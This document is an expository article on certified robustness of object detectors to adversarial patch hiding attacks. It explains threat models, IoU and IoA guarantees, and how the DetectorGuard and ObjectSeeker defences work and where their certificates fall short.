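# Certified robustness to adversarial patches for object detectors

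## Object detectors, hiding patches and the idea of a certificate

An object detector is a computer vision model that lists the objects in an image, with a position and a category for each. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and security cameras use them to find people. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that disrupts such a model when the pattern is in the camera's view. A patch hiding attack uses such a pattern to make the detector miss an object. The most obvious danger is that a car will fail to detect a pedestrian.

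A certified defence adds computation around the detector and comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a particular object in a particular image. The first proofs of this kind were for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first such proof for detectors facing hiding attacks, and *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certified more objects using a different method.

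### What a detector returns and how to score it

An image is a grid of $W$ by $H$ pixels with $C$ colour values each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each object it finds, the detector returns a box

$$b = (x_{\min},\ y_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ y_{\max},\ \ell,\ c).$$

The four coordinates define a rectangle, $\ell$ is the class label ("person", "car") and $c$ is a confidence between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a confidence threshold, and the detector discards every box whose confidence is below it.

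A predicted box is usually scored as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the true box, which a human annotator has drawn. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is a square 100 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is 40 pixels too far to the right, they share 6,000 pixels and cover 14,000, so the IoU drops to 0.43. With the common cut-off of 0.5, only the first prediction counts as correct.

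A correct box is a true positive, any other predicted box is a false positive, and a true object without a correct box is a false negative. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Take four true objects and five predicted boxes, with confidences 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (correct), 0.70 (wrong), 0.60 (correct) and 0.30 (wrong):

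| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision removes the dependence on any one threshold by averaging precision over the levels of recall. In the example, precision is 1 when the detector has found the first object, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The detector never finds the fourth object, which counts as 0, so the average is 0.69. Researchers write AP0.5 for this number when the IoU cut-off is 0.5, and they often report its mean over all classes as mAP.

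A hiding attack creates false negatives, which lower recall. Clean recall, meaning recall with no attack, is therefore the baseline for what follows.

### The attack as a formula

Older research on adversarial examples let the attacker change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, which is hard to do to a real street. A patch attacker changes few pixels but may change them as much as he likes. Xiang and colleagues write the attacked image $x'$ as

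$$x' = x \odot r + x'' \odot (1 - r), \qquad r \in \mathcal{R}.$$

Here $r$ is a grid the size of the image, with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original pixels outside the patch. The second fills the patch with $x''$, which the attacker chooses freely. (Xiang and Mittal use 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, but the attack is the same.) The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the regions open to the attacker. It defines the threat model, meaning the number of patches, their size, their shape and where they may go, such as "one square covering 1% of the pixels, anywhere far from the object".

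The patch can have any content as long as its pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that an earlier method, DPatch, had ignored this limit. DPatch cut the mAP of the detector YOLOv3 from 55.4% to 9.2% when pixel values could fall outside that range, but only to 39.6% when they had to stay within it.

Their own method did far better within the legal range. It starts from a patch, computes how each pixel affects the detector's error, shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the error, and repeats this over many images, positions and lighting levels. The resulting patch lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 13.8%, and from 40.9% to 7.2% at the stricter confidence threshold common in real-time use. A copy printed on ordinary paper also suppressed detections in front of a webcam, but it had less effect on distant objects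 and failed against some confident detections.

Newer detectors are still vulnerable to hiding attacks. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, ran these attacks on eleven detectors and measured an average AP0.5 for persons of 30.7% without any defence. Choosing a different architecture seems to offer little protection. *DisPatch* (2025) reports that DETR, a transformer-based detector, withstood three attacks better than YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, but its relative DDETR was the weakest of the eleven detectors in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, at 4.6%.

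### Where the patch may sit

Certificates for detectors come in three versions, depending on where the attacker can place the patch. A far-patch lies well away from the object, a close-patch lies near it, and an over-patch lies on it. These versions correspond to different attackers. For example, someone who can put a poster on a wall may be unable to stick anything to the car in front of it.

The two main defences define far-, close- and over-patches differently. For Xiang and colleagues, a patch is far when the smallest gap between patch and object, along the height and width of the image, exceeds 10% of that dimension. It is an over-patch if any of its pixels falls inside the object's box, and everything in between is close. Xiang and Mittal measure distance on the coarser grid of features that their network computes, where an image of 416 by 416 pixels becomes 48 by 48 cells. A patch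 less than 8 cells from the object is close, and only a patch wholly on the object is an over-patch. A patch that straddles the edge of a car would therefore be an over-patch under the first definition and a close-patch under the second, so published figures for the same category do not always cover the same attacks.

It is easy to accept that a patch on a person's chest can hide the person, since it covers part of the evidence. It is stranger that a patch can hide an object it does not touch. Lee and Kolter placed their patches at random, so some of them will have touched objects, and their results do not isolate this effect. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) isolated it in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They fixed a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, under 6% of the image, in the top-left corner and kept only images in which it touched no object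 of the target class. The mAP of YOLOv2 fell from 76.0% to 55.4%, and by almost 35 points for trains and aeroplanes. A white square or random noise in the same corner did no harm, so the damage came from the computed pattern. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) describes a similar contrast for YOLOv5, which withstood patches of random noise but failed against adversarial ones.

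This happens because fast detectors process the whole image in a single pass, and each output depends on a region of the input called its receptive field. In a deep network that region can span the entire image, so pixels in the corner can affect the output for a pedestrian in the middle. This context usually helps, since a blurred shape on a road, for example, is probably a vehicle. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) lists the use of context among the reasons detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, but the experiment by Saha and colleagues shows that attackers can also exploit it. Older detectors such as R-CNN ran a separate pass for every candidate region and did not use context in this way, but they were slower and less accurate. When Saha and colleagues shrank the filters in the later layers of YOLOv2 to narrow its receptive fields, its accuracy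 on clean images became poor.

### What a certificate adds to a test

Most defences against patches rely on an observation about what patches look like. Local Gradient Smoothing, for instance, damps image areas where pixel values change sharply, because adversarial patches tend to be full of such changes. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested it on ImageNet classifiers in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. With a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, the defended classifier was 78% accurate when the attacker ignored the smoothing, but 14% accurate when the attacker included the smoothing step in computing the patch. With a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, the figures were 71% and 3%. A second defence, Digital Watermarking, fell from 56% to 13% on the smaller patch. The attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image.

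An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the patch around it. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass the existing defences for detectors too, though defences with complex or random components were among those that held up better. NutNet performed best in their ordinary tests, raising the average AP0.5 for detecting people from 30.7% to 76.5%. This large gain against the patches they tried doesn't guarantee protection against a new one. *DisPatch* uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace suspicious regions with harmless content. Its evaluation includes adaptive attacks, but the failure of those attacks doesn't prove that others would fail.

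Chiang and colleagues put the difference in terms of bounds. Accuracy under the attacks someone has tried is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, because a stronger attack may exist. A certificate gives a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \ \le\ \text{accuracy under the worst attack} \ \le\ \text{accuracy under the attacks tried}.$$

A certificate is a proof that the output is acceptable for every image $x'$ that the threat model allows. Testing every such image is infeasible, since even a small patch has more possible contents than any computer could try. The proof must instead identify a part of the calculation that the patch cannot affect, whatever its content, and show that this part is enough to guarantee an acceptable output. If the proof fails, the object may still be safe.

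### Running the defence and certifying it

The term "certified defence" covers two procedures that need different inputs. Inference runs in deployment. It takes an image, which may or may not contain a patch, and returns boxes or, in some defences, an alert. Certification runs offline. It takes a clean image, the true box of one object and the set $\mathcal{R}$ of allowed patch regions, checks each region in turn, and returns yes only if the object is safe whichever region the patch occupies.

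Determining whether an object has a certificate requires its true box and a scene known to be clean. A car on the road has neither, so it cannot determine whether the pedestrian ahead has a certificate. Engineers instead have certified recall, the share of true objects in a labelled test set that have a certificate.

Zheng and colleagues write that certified defences are limited by a predefined patch size and number. This is true of every certificate because, as Xiang and colleagues note, nobody can certify against an attacker of unknown or unlimited power. But it can mislead as a description of the defence itself, since ObjectSeeker's inference procedure does not use the patch's size, shape or position. The same system, unchanged, can have one certified recall for small squares and another for long strips.

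### Two ideas from image classifiers

Chiang and colleagues computed their certificate by tracking, layer by layer, the highest and lowest values that each unit of a network could take under attack. Training with this method took a lot of computation, and the method did not scale to large photographs. The two certified detectors build on later techniques. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, traces these techniques across 17 defences.

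One technique limits how many features a patch can touch. If every feature sees only a small window of the image, a patch can corrupt only the features whose windows overlap it. For a patch $p$ pixels wide, windows $f$ pixels wide and a step of $s$ pixels between neighbouring windows, the number of corrupted features along each axis is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + f - 1}{s} \right\rceil .$$

If a patch is 32 pixels wide and each feature depends on a 33-pixel window, with windows spaced 8 pixels apart, the patch can affect at most 8 features along each side, or 64 of the 2,304 features in a 48-by-48 grid. ResNet-50, a standard network, has windows 483 pixels wide, which is wider than a whole 416-pixel image, so window size doesn't limit how many features a patch can affect.

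The defence must then combine the features so that a corrupted minority cannot change the result. Suppose 100 windows vote on the label and a patch can reach 10 of them. If the true label leads by 62 votes to 38, the attacker can at best reduce this to 52 to 48, and the label stands. A lead of more than twice the number of reachable votes is always enough. The drawback is lower accuracy even without an attack, because small windows contain little information. Classifiers of this type reached about 50–70% accuracy on ImageNet when undefended models exceeded 80%. DetectorGuard adopts this technique.

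ObjectSeeker inherits the other one, which is to blank out the patch. Nobody knows where the patch is, so the defence tries many masks. Let $m$ be a mask with 0 where it blanks the image and 1 elsewhere. If the mask covers the whole patch, then $m$ is 0 wherever $r$ is 0, the attacker's term drops out of the formula, and

$$x' \odot m = x \odot m .$$

If a mask covers the whole patch, the masked attacked image is identical to the masked clean image, so the model gives the same output on both. The certifier can compute that output in advance from the clean image, which is why a check on clean images can prove something about attacked ones.

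The classifier defence *Minority Reports* slides a mask across every position in the image and raises an alert when the resulting labels disagree. Its certificate requires every masked version of the clean image to get the correct label, so that any wrong label an attacker produces will disagree with at least one correct label. *PatchCleanser* (2021) adds a second round of masks to work out which label to trust, so it returns a label instead of an alert. Masking works with any model and can keep accuracy high on clean images, but the model has to run once for every mask, which means dozens of runs per image or more.

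### From one label to a list of boxes

A certified classifier protects one label per image. In a photograph of ten cars and a pedestrian, the label "street" can stay correct under every allowed patch even though a patch makes a detector miss the pedestrian. A detector has to get an unknown number of objects right, each with its own position. A patch far from one object may cover another, so robustness has to be certified for each object separately.

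Xiang and Mittal started from the idea of running a certified classifier on each part of the image, but they saw that errors would accumulate across the many parts. A window of 8 by 8 cells has 1,681 possible positions on a 48-by-48 grid. If the classifier mistook background for an object in only 1% of them, a typical image would have about 17 false detections even without an attack.

Masking is difficult for a different reason, which is that a detector's output normally varies from mask to mask. A mask that covers a car removes the car's box, and one that covers half of it usually changes the box, so disagreement between masks is not the warning sign it would be for a classifier. The defence has to merge many partial and duplicate boxes into one list. Some of those boxes come from images in which the patch is still visible, so the attacker can add boxes designed to disrupt the merging. A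 proof therefore has to track the object's box through the merging step to the final output.

Both detector defences also guarantee less than the IoU rule requires on clean images. A detector cannot be expected to outline a whole dog precisely when a patch covers half of it, so the guaranteed box need only cover part of the dog. This coverage is measured by intersection over area (IoA). DetectorGuard may raise an alert instead of returning such a box.

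## Stating what must be guaranteed for each object

Two detectors can both have a proof that no patch will hide a certain pedestrian, yet behave differently under attack. One might return a box that covers only the pedestrian's legs, while the other returns an alert and no boxes. Both proofs can be correct because they define hiding differently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes. For detectors, a sensible first step is to state what the proof must establish for each object.

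Xiang and colleagues start from a clean image $x$ and one object in it with true box $b_{\text{gt}}$. For every attacked image $x'$ that the threat model allows, the defence's output must contain at least one box $b'$ with

$$\text{IoA}(b_{\text{gt}}, b') = \frac{|b_{\text{gt}} \cap b'|}{|b_{\text{gt}}|} > T.$$

The bars denote area and $\cap$ is the region where the two boxes overlap, so IoA is the fraction of the true object's box that the predicted box covers. The certification threshold $T$, between 0 and 1, sets how large that fraction must be. If the two boxes have different class labels, Xiang and colleagues treat the overlap as empty, so IoA is 0 and the predicted box doesn't count.

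Whoever specifies a defence can vary this statement by accepting an alert in place of the box, replacing IoA with IoU, dropping the label requirement, or changing $T$.

### A box or an alert

A robust-prediction defence, such as ObjectSeeker, must output boxes even under attack. An alerting defence, such as DetectorGuard, may instead report an attack and withhold its predictions. Xiang and Mittal count DetectorGuard as robust for an object if it detects the object correctly on the clean image and, on every attacked version, either returns a box covering part of the object or raises an alert. They intend it for uses such as a car that hands control back to its driver after an alert.

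An alert removes every box in the image, including boxes for objects that the patch did not affect. An attacker who cannot hide a pedestrian may therefore still be able to trigger alerts continuously without invalidating any certificate. This is a nuisance in a car with an attentive driver, but the operator of a delivery robot with nobody on board has to decide in advance what the robot does when it has no detections.

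The research on image classifiers makes the same distinction, but its vocabulary is confusing in this context. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, define two kinds of certified defence for a classifier that gives image $x$ the label $g(x)$ and may also issue a warning. Under "certified detection", the defence must warn whenever a patch changes the label:

$$g(x') \neq g(x) \ \Rightarrow\ \text{warning on } x', \qquad \text{for every allowed } x'.$$

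Under "certified recovery", the label must stay the same, so $g(x') = g(x)$ for every allowed $x'$. In "certified detection", the word "detection" refers to detecting an attack, not detecting objects. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it in the same way. A search for "certified detection" therefore mostly finds work on classifiers. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are both object detectors, but in this vocabulary DetectorGuard belongs with certified detection and ObjectSeeker is closer to certified recovery.

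*CrossCert* adds a third guarantee, against unwanted alerts. An image is "certifiably unwavering" if no allowed patch can change its correct label or trigger an alert. On ImageNet, *CrossCert* reached up to 44.68% accuracy by this standard. DetectorGuard has no comparable guarantee, so its certificates don't limit how often an attacker can trigger an alert. ObjectSeeker never raises alerts, so it doesn't need this guarantee.

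### Measuring the overlap

IoA and IoU agree when the predicted box lies inside the true box, and they diverge as the predicted box grows. Suppose the true box is a square 100 pixels wide in an image of 416 by 416 pixels:

| Predicted box | IoA | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| A strip 10 pixels wide along the object's left edge | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The left half of the object | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same size as the object, 40 pixels too far right | 0.60 | 0.43 |
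| A square 300 pixels wide that contains the object | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| The whole image | 1.00 | 0.06 |

IoA suits attacks meant to make the object disappear, because it measures how much of the object the detector's box still covers. Unlike IoA, IoU also penalizes a box that is far too large, so a guarantee on IoU is stronger and harder to prove.

Xiang and colleagues built a variant of ObjectSeeker that certifies IoU, but only against far-patches, because the defence uses IoU to recognise duplicate boxes. When a mask is far from a car, the detector draws nearly the same box around the car as it would without the mask, so boxes from different masked images have high IoU and are easy to merge. When two masks each cover part of the car, the resulting partial boxes may barely overlap, and the defence can no longer use IoU to match them to the same car. Against far-patches, the variant certified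 an IoU above 0.5 for 34.9% or 48.3% of the objects in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with 20 object classes, depending on the detector used.

### Protecting the label

DetectorGuard does not guarantee the class label, because it compares the detector's boxes with an objectness map, a grid that marks where objects appear to be but not their classes. Xiang and Mittal argue that this is often tolerable, since a self-driving car will still stop if its detector labels another car as a pedestrian. Where the class matters, as with traffic signs, they suggest passing the detected region to a separate robust classifier. That works only if the region contains enough of the sign, which DetectorGuard does not guarantee.

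ObjectSeeker can either certify an object's label or ignore it. It certifies somewhat more objects when it ignores labels, because a detector that sees only part of a motorbike may call it a bicycle. A comparison of the two defences should therefore use ObjectSeeker's label-free results, which Xiang and colleagues report for this purpose.

Their taxonomy combines the kind of output with the measure of overlap to give four notions of robustness. With the two systems in place, and their guarantees for labels and $T$ added, it looks like this:

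| | Alerting defence | Robust-prediction defence |
|---|---|---|
| IoA | Notion I: DetectorGuard ($T = 0$ only, no guarantee for the label) | Notion II: ObjectSeeker (any $T$ below 1, label optional) |
| IoU | Notion III: no system | Notion IV: ObjectSeeker's variant (far-patches only) |

Xiang and colleagues regard Notion IV as the ultimate goal, but most published certificates for these two systems use IoA with $T = 0$. The inequality is strict, so the defence must output a box that overlaps the object, however small the overlap.

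### One box over the whole image

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a defence with IoA robustness might output boxes that cover the entire image. For example, in a street scene with three cars and a pedestrian, all certified, an attacker's patch could make the base detector (the ordinary detector inside the defence) return a single box that covers the whole image.

DetectorGuard first computes the objectness map, which shows activity where the cars and the pedestrian are. For each of the detector's boxes that contains any active cells, it clears all the cells inside, on the assumption that the box accounts for them. It then raises an alert if any cluster of active cells remains. The attacker's box covers the whole image, so DetectorGuard clears the entire map, raises no alert, and outputs only that box.

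The certificate still holds. It rests on a proof that, under any allowed patch, enough active cells remain inside the object's true box to form a cluster. If no predicted box overlapped the object, the cluster would stay and trigger the alert. The absence of an alert therefore implies that some box overlaps the object, and the attacker's box does. But the system's output no longer shows where the pedestrian is. The class is lost too, because the clearing step ignores labels, so a box labeled "sheep" would also prevent the alert.

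A very small box can satisfy DetectorGuard's guarantee too. Under the default settings, a cluster needs at least 24 active cells close together. If an object has 30 active cells and its only remaining box clears 7 of them, less than a quarter, the 23 left are too few for an alert. Xiang and Mittal point out that the operator can lower the threshold at which a cell becomes active. This makes more cells active, so the attacker has to leave a larger box to avoid an alert, but it also makes false alerts on clean images more likely.

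ObjectSeeker reaches a similar result with a different method. It collects base boxes from the full image and masked boxes from images with one part blanked out. It then discards a masked box as a duplicate if a base box with the same label covers more than 60% of it. Suppose the attacker's box is labelled "car". It completely covers every masked car box, so the defence discards them all and keeps the attacker's box. That box has an IoA of 1 with each of the three cars, so their certificates hold for any $T$ below 1. In general, the defence discards a good masked box only if a base box covers most of it, and that base box always reaches the output.

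Under the definition above, a "car" box has no overlap with a masked box labelled "person", so the pedestrian's masked box is kept. To hide the pedestrian's position as well, the attacker would need a second box over the whole image, labelled "person". When ObjectSeeker certifies labels, it can therefore lose an object's location but still report that an object of that class is present.

The attacker does not need to go through the base detector to achieve this. ObjectSeeker groups similar masked boxes that survive the first step and replaces each group with one box that covers all its members. In masked images that still show the patch, the attacker may be able to produce a huge "car" box. This box contains the genuine masked car boxes, so they all fall into the same group and the merged box is also huge. The proof still holds because merging never reduces IoA.

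### When an alert is worth as much as a box

Under IoA, a robust-prediction guarantee is no harder to achieve than an alerting one, although it looks strictly better. Any robust-prediction defence is also an alerting defence that never alerts, and Xiang and colleagues show that an alerting defence can be converted into a robust-prediction one. When the converted defence detects an attack, it returns one box over the whole image for every class it knows (20 boxes for VOC) instead of raising an alert. Each object then has a box with the right label and an IoA of 1, so every object that had a certificate before the conversion keeps it.

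Under IoA, then, the two kinds of defence are equally strong in what they can certify. ObjectSeeker's merging step therefore adds nothing to its IoA certificates. Xiang and colleagues could replace it with an alert, or with boxes over the whole image, and certify the same objects.

The argument fails under IoU. The IoU between an object and a box over the whole image is the fraction of the image that the object fills. For the 100-pixel square above, that is 0.06. An IoU above 0.5 would require the object to fill more than half the image, and two objects that do not overlap cannot both do so. An alerting defence with IoU robustness therefore can't be converted this way, and the merging step becomes necessary.

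Even under IoA, the equivalence applies only to the certificates. On a clean image that triggers a false alert, the converted defence outputs 20 useless boxes, while a defence such as ObjectSeeker may still return reasonable ones. This advantage matters in everyday use but is not reflected in certified recall.

The conversion also raises an objection to IoA, because a defence could certify every object in the dataset by returning a whole-image box for every class on every image, attacked or clean. Xiang and colleagues reply that such a defence would be useless on clean images, where researchers score boxes by IoU. Nearly all of its boxes would count as false positives, and its average precision would collapse. The defence isn't given the information about which images contain a patch, so it would have to detect attacks before it could limit the whole-image boxes to attacked images.

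This reply works against the trivial defence, and it means certified recall has little meaning unless clean performance is reported beside it. They add that IoA robustness also requires correct labels, which are hard to obtain. That point is weaker, because their own conversion supplies every label by returning a box for every class. The reply also doesn't make the output under attack more informative. A defence can score well on clean images and earn many IoA certificates, yet its output to a car under attack may show only that a pedestrian is somewhere in view.

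### Choosing T for a task

DetectorGuard certifies only $T = 0$, but $T$ can be chosen for ObjectSeeker. Xiang and colleagues suggest that $T = 0$ could be enough for counting objects and for detecting or recognising traffic signs. They suggest a larger value for a robot that has to move among many large obstacles without touching any.

For counting, any box on an object is enough to register it, so requiring more coverage brings little benefit. But no value of $T$ ensures that different objects have different boxes. If ten people stand in a shop, one "person" box over the whole image has an IoA of 1 with each of them, so all ten certificates hold even though the count is one. With IoU and a threshold of 0.5 or more, two people whose true boxes do not overlap could not share a box, because more than half of the shared box would have to lie inside each true box.

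For reading signs, the choice of $T$ depends on which model does the reading. If the detector has a separate class for each kind of sign and ObjectSeeker certifies the label, $T = 0$ is adequate, because a box that touches only the edge of a stop sign is still labeled "stop sign". If the detector only finds signs and a second model reads the number from the cropped region, the designer needs a high $T$, because a sliver of the sign is useless. Ideally, the guarantee would also limit the size of the box, since a crop of the whole street is also hard to read.

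To avoid collisions, a car that brakes for anything in its path needs only to detect that something is there, and Xiang and Mittal argue on this basis that detecting part of a pedestrian or a car is sufficient. A robot that steers around obstacles must also detect how far they extend. Suppose an obstacle is 200 pixels wide and the guaranteed box covers only the leftmost 20. The certificate holds at $T = 0$, but the planner may treat the other 180 pixels as free space and steer the robot into them. With $T = 0.8$, the box can miss at most a fifth of the obstacle, such as a strip 40 pixels wide. If the box is too large, the robot can find no free path and stops, which is safe in a warehouse but less safe on a motorway.

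A larger $T$ yields fewer certificates, mainly against over-patches, because a patch in the middle of an object can limit how much of the object any box covers. Against patches that do not touch the object, Xiang and colleagues found certified recall fairly stable until $T$ became large. The choice of $T$ also affects how an engineer should tune the defence, because lowering the 60% threshold for discarding duplicates reduces certified recall only slightly when $T = 0$ but sharply when $T = 0.2$. If the task is undecided, Xiang and colleagues recommend reporting certified recall at several values of $T$ or averaging over them.

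### What the certificates leave out

Each certificate covers one object. If every object in an image has a certificate for the same set of patch locations, then for any patch in that set, the detector still outputs a box for each object or, with DetectorGuard, raises an alert. But "far" is relative to the object, so far-patch certificates for a pedestrian and a car together cover only patches that are far from both. Certified recall is calculated over all objects in a dataset, so it doesn't show how many images are fully protected. A value of 60% could mean that six images in ten are fully protected, or that every image has ten objects of which four are unprotected.

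An object that the defence misses completely on the clean image cannot have a certificate. DetectorGuard's certifier enforces this directly by rejecting any object that the system does not detect correctly without an attack. ObjectSeeker's certifier has no such check, but the limit follows from the definition of a certificate. An attacker may fill the patch with the original pixels, so the clean image is one of the allowed images and a certified object must have a box there too. However, that box only has to satisfy the IoA condition, while clean recall requires an IoU above 0.5, so an object can count as missed on the clean image and still have an ObjectSeeker certificate. This explains how certified recall exceeded clean recall on the driving dataset KITTI, where ObjectSeeker with the detector YOLOR reached 82.3% certified recall against far-patches at a clean recall of 80%.

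Neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker certifies images that arrive after deployment. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification at that stage, for images that already contain a patch.

### Boxes the attacker invents

The guarantee requires at least one good box per object and does not constrain the rest of the output. Xiang and colleagues compare this to list decoding, in which a decoder returns several candidates and succeeds if the right ones are among them. An attacker can therefore still make the detector report objects that do not exist. Such a false-positive attack can make a car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there.

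Neither defence has a certified limit on false boxes. DetectorGuard returns the base detector's list unchanged when it raises no alert. A box where the objectness map is empty raises no alert, because DetectorGuard treats the box as a real object that the map missed. ObjectSeeker also keeps every base box and may add more. By default it runs the detector on 120 masked images. Its masks come in pairs that blank out opposite sides of the image, so at least half of the masked images still show some of the patch. Each of these gives the attacker another chance to create a false box that may reach the output.

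Xiang and Mittal propose extending DetectorGuard with an auxiliary classifier, which can be any robust image classifier. The extension crops the image to each box in the detector's output and classifies the crop. If the label is "background", the extension deletes the box. Otherwise it keeps the box and gives it the classifier's label, which also corrects some wrong labels.

Xiang and Mittal's case for the extension depends on how much of the false box the patch fills. If the patch fills little or none of it, the classifier receives mostly ordinary background and will probably label it as background. If the patch fills most of the box, the classifier may misclassify it, but the box then lies roughly on the patch. They consider this acceptable because the detector has found a real object in the scene and a patch has no correct label anyway. It may be less acceptable for a car, since a poster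 detected as a pedestrian can still make the car brake.

They describe the extension as a strong empirical defence, without a proof. A proof would have to replace the word "probably" in the first situation with a guarantee for every box the attacker might produce. An image of 416 by 416 pixels has about 7.5 billion possible boxes with corners on whole pixels, and the attacker influences which ones the detector returns. Robust classifiers certify only some of their inputs, so a few uncertified background crops would make an attack possible. In the second situation, they accept that there will be a false box.

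The extension could also invalidate the existing certificates. Xiang and Mittal apply the classifier to the final output, after DetectorGuard has compared the original boxes with the objectness map. The attacker's box over the whole image clears the map and prevents the alert. If the classifier then labels the whole image "background", the extension deletes the box, and the system returns an empty list without any warning. The original proof guarantees an overlapping box only in the unfiltered list.

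Filtering the boxes before the comparison would avoid this. DetectorGuard's proof holds for any list of boxes, so deleting the attacker's box would leave the objectness unexplained and trigger the alert. The certifier would have to check that the filter keeps the object's box on the clean image. Any real object that the classifier mistook for background could also cause a false alert.

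## Building a detector that raises an alert: DetectorGuard

DetectorGuard runs two models on every image. One is an ordinary detector, which is accurate but easy to attack. The other is an image classifier built so that a patch can change only a limited part of its output. This design considerably reduces the classifier's accuracy. Xiang and Mittal use the classifier only to check the detector. If the classifier finds an object where the detector has returned no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes.

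DetectorGuard has three modules. The base detector is an ordinary object detector that predicts bounding boxes, the objectness predictor computes an objectness map, and the objectness explainer compares the map with the boxes.

### The base detector

Any detector can serve as the base detector. Xiang and Mittal use YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, and they also simulate a "perfect clean detector" that returns the annotated true boxes on every clean image. This simulated detector lets them study the other two modules without a base detector's ordinary mistakes. They assume that patches can fool it like any other detector.

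The proof assumes nothing about how the base detector behaves under attack. The attacker may control its whole output and add, move or remove boxes, so all of the robustness has to come from the objectness map.

### Collecting evidence from small squares

The objectness predictor starts with a network called BagNet-33. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced it to make image classification easier to interpret. BagNet-33 is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 filters. A 3-by-3 filter combines each position with its neighbours, so every layer of these filters widens the region that a feature depends on, while a 1-by-1 filter does not mix positions. Because few 3-by-3 filters remain, each final feature depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels.

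A linear layer then turns each feature into one number per class, called a local logit, which measures how strongly that square suggests the class. To classify a whole image, BagNet averages the local logits over all squares, so each square's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the image. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Even so, the correct label was among BagNet-33's top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images. This independence helps a defence because a patch cannot alter the evidence from squares it does not touch.

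Xiang and Mittal fine-tune BagNet-33 on detection datasets. They train it to label the features inside each annotated box correctly and the features outside all boxes as "background". Each cell of the 48-by-48 grid holds one feature.

A patch can still change the local logits in the cells it touches. If those logits could take any value, an attacker could give a single cell a logit of minus one million for "person" and outweigh all the genuine evidence nearby. The predictor prevents this by clipping negative logits to zero. The attacker can then erase the evidence in the cells the patch touches, but cannot cancel the evidence in other cells.

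Clipping negative logits to zero reduces accuracy only slightly. In *PatchGuard*, a certified defence for image classifiers, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found that these logits contribute little to correct predictions on clean images. Clipping them lowered BagNet-33's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, from 91.3% to 90.8%.

DetectorGuard sets no upper limit on the logits. This would be dangerous in a classifier, where one huge logit for the wrong class can decide the label. In DetectorGuard, a huge logit for any object class adds activity to the map and makes an alert more likely, so it does not help an attacker hide an object.

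### From local evidence to a map

The predictor next slides a window of 8 by 8 cells over the grid and adds up the clipped logits inside it, separately for each class. BagNet runs only once per image, since all 1,681 window positions reuse the same features. Each cell then receives the total score of all the windows that contain it. Let $v_k(u)$ be the clipped logit of class $k$ in cell $u$. The score of cell $c$ for class $k$ is

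$$S_k(c) = \sum_{W \ni c}\ \sum_{u \in W} v_k(u),$$

where $W$ runs over the windows that contain $c$. (If the classifier averages the logits in a window instead of adding them, the scores change only by a constant factor.)

The predictor keeps the highest score among the object classes and discards the label. It also ignores the score for "background", so an attacker gains nothing by raising it. The last step is to binarise the map, which means marking a cell as active (1) or inactive (0):

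$$c \text{ is active if } \max_{k \,\neq\, \text{background}} S_k(c) > 64\,\theta.$$

The threshold $\theta$ is 32 for PASCAL VOC, 36 for MS COCO (a harder dataset with 80 object classes) and 11 for KITTI. Most cells belong to 64 windows, so a cell is active when the windows around it have an average score above $\theta$ for some object class.

This reduces how much errors accumulate over 1,681 windows. A single window that mistakes background for a dog adds its score to 64 cells, but it is only one of 64 contributions to each. It would need a score above $64\,\theta$ to activate them alone. As a side effect, the published algorithm makes objects near the border of the image harder to register, because a cell in the corner of the grid belongs to just one window but has to pass the same threshold.

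### Comparing the map with the boxes

The objectness explainer applies three rules:

| Base detector | Objectness map | Name of the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Active cells inside the box | Match | Keep the box |
| No box | Cluster of active cells | Malicious mismatch | Raise an alert and withhold all boxes |
| Box | No active cells inside the box | Benign mismatch | Keep the box |

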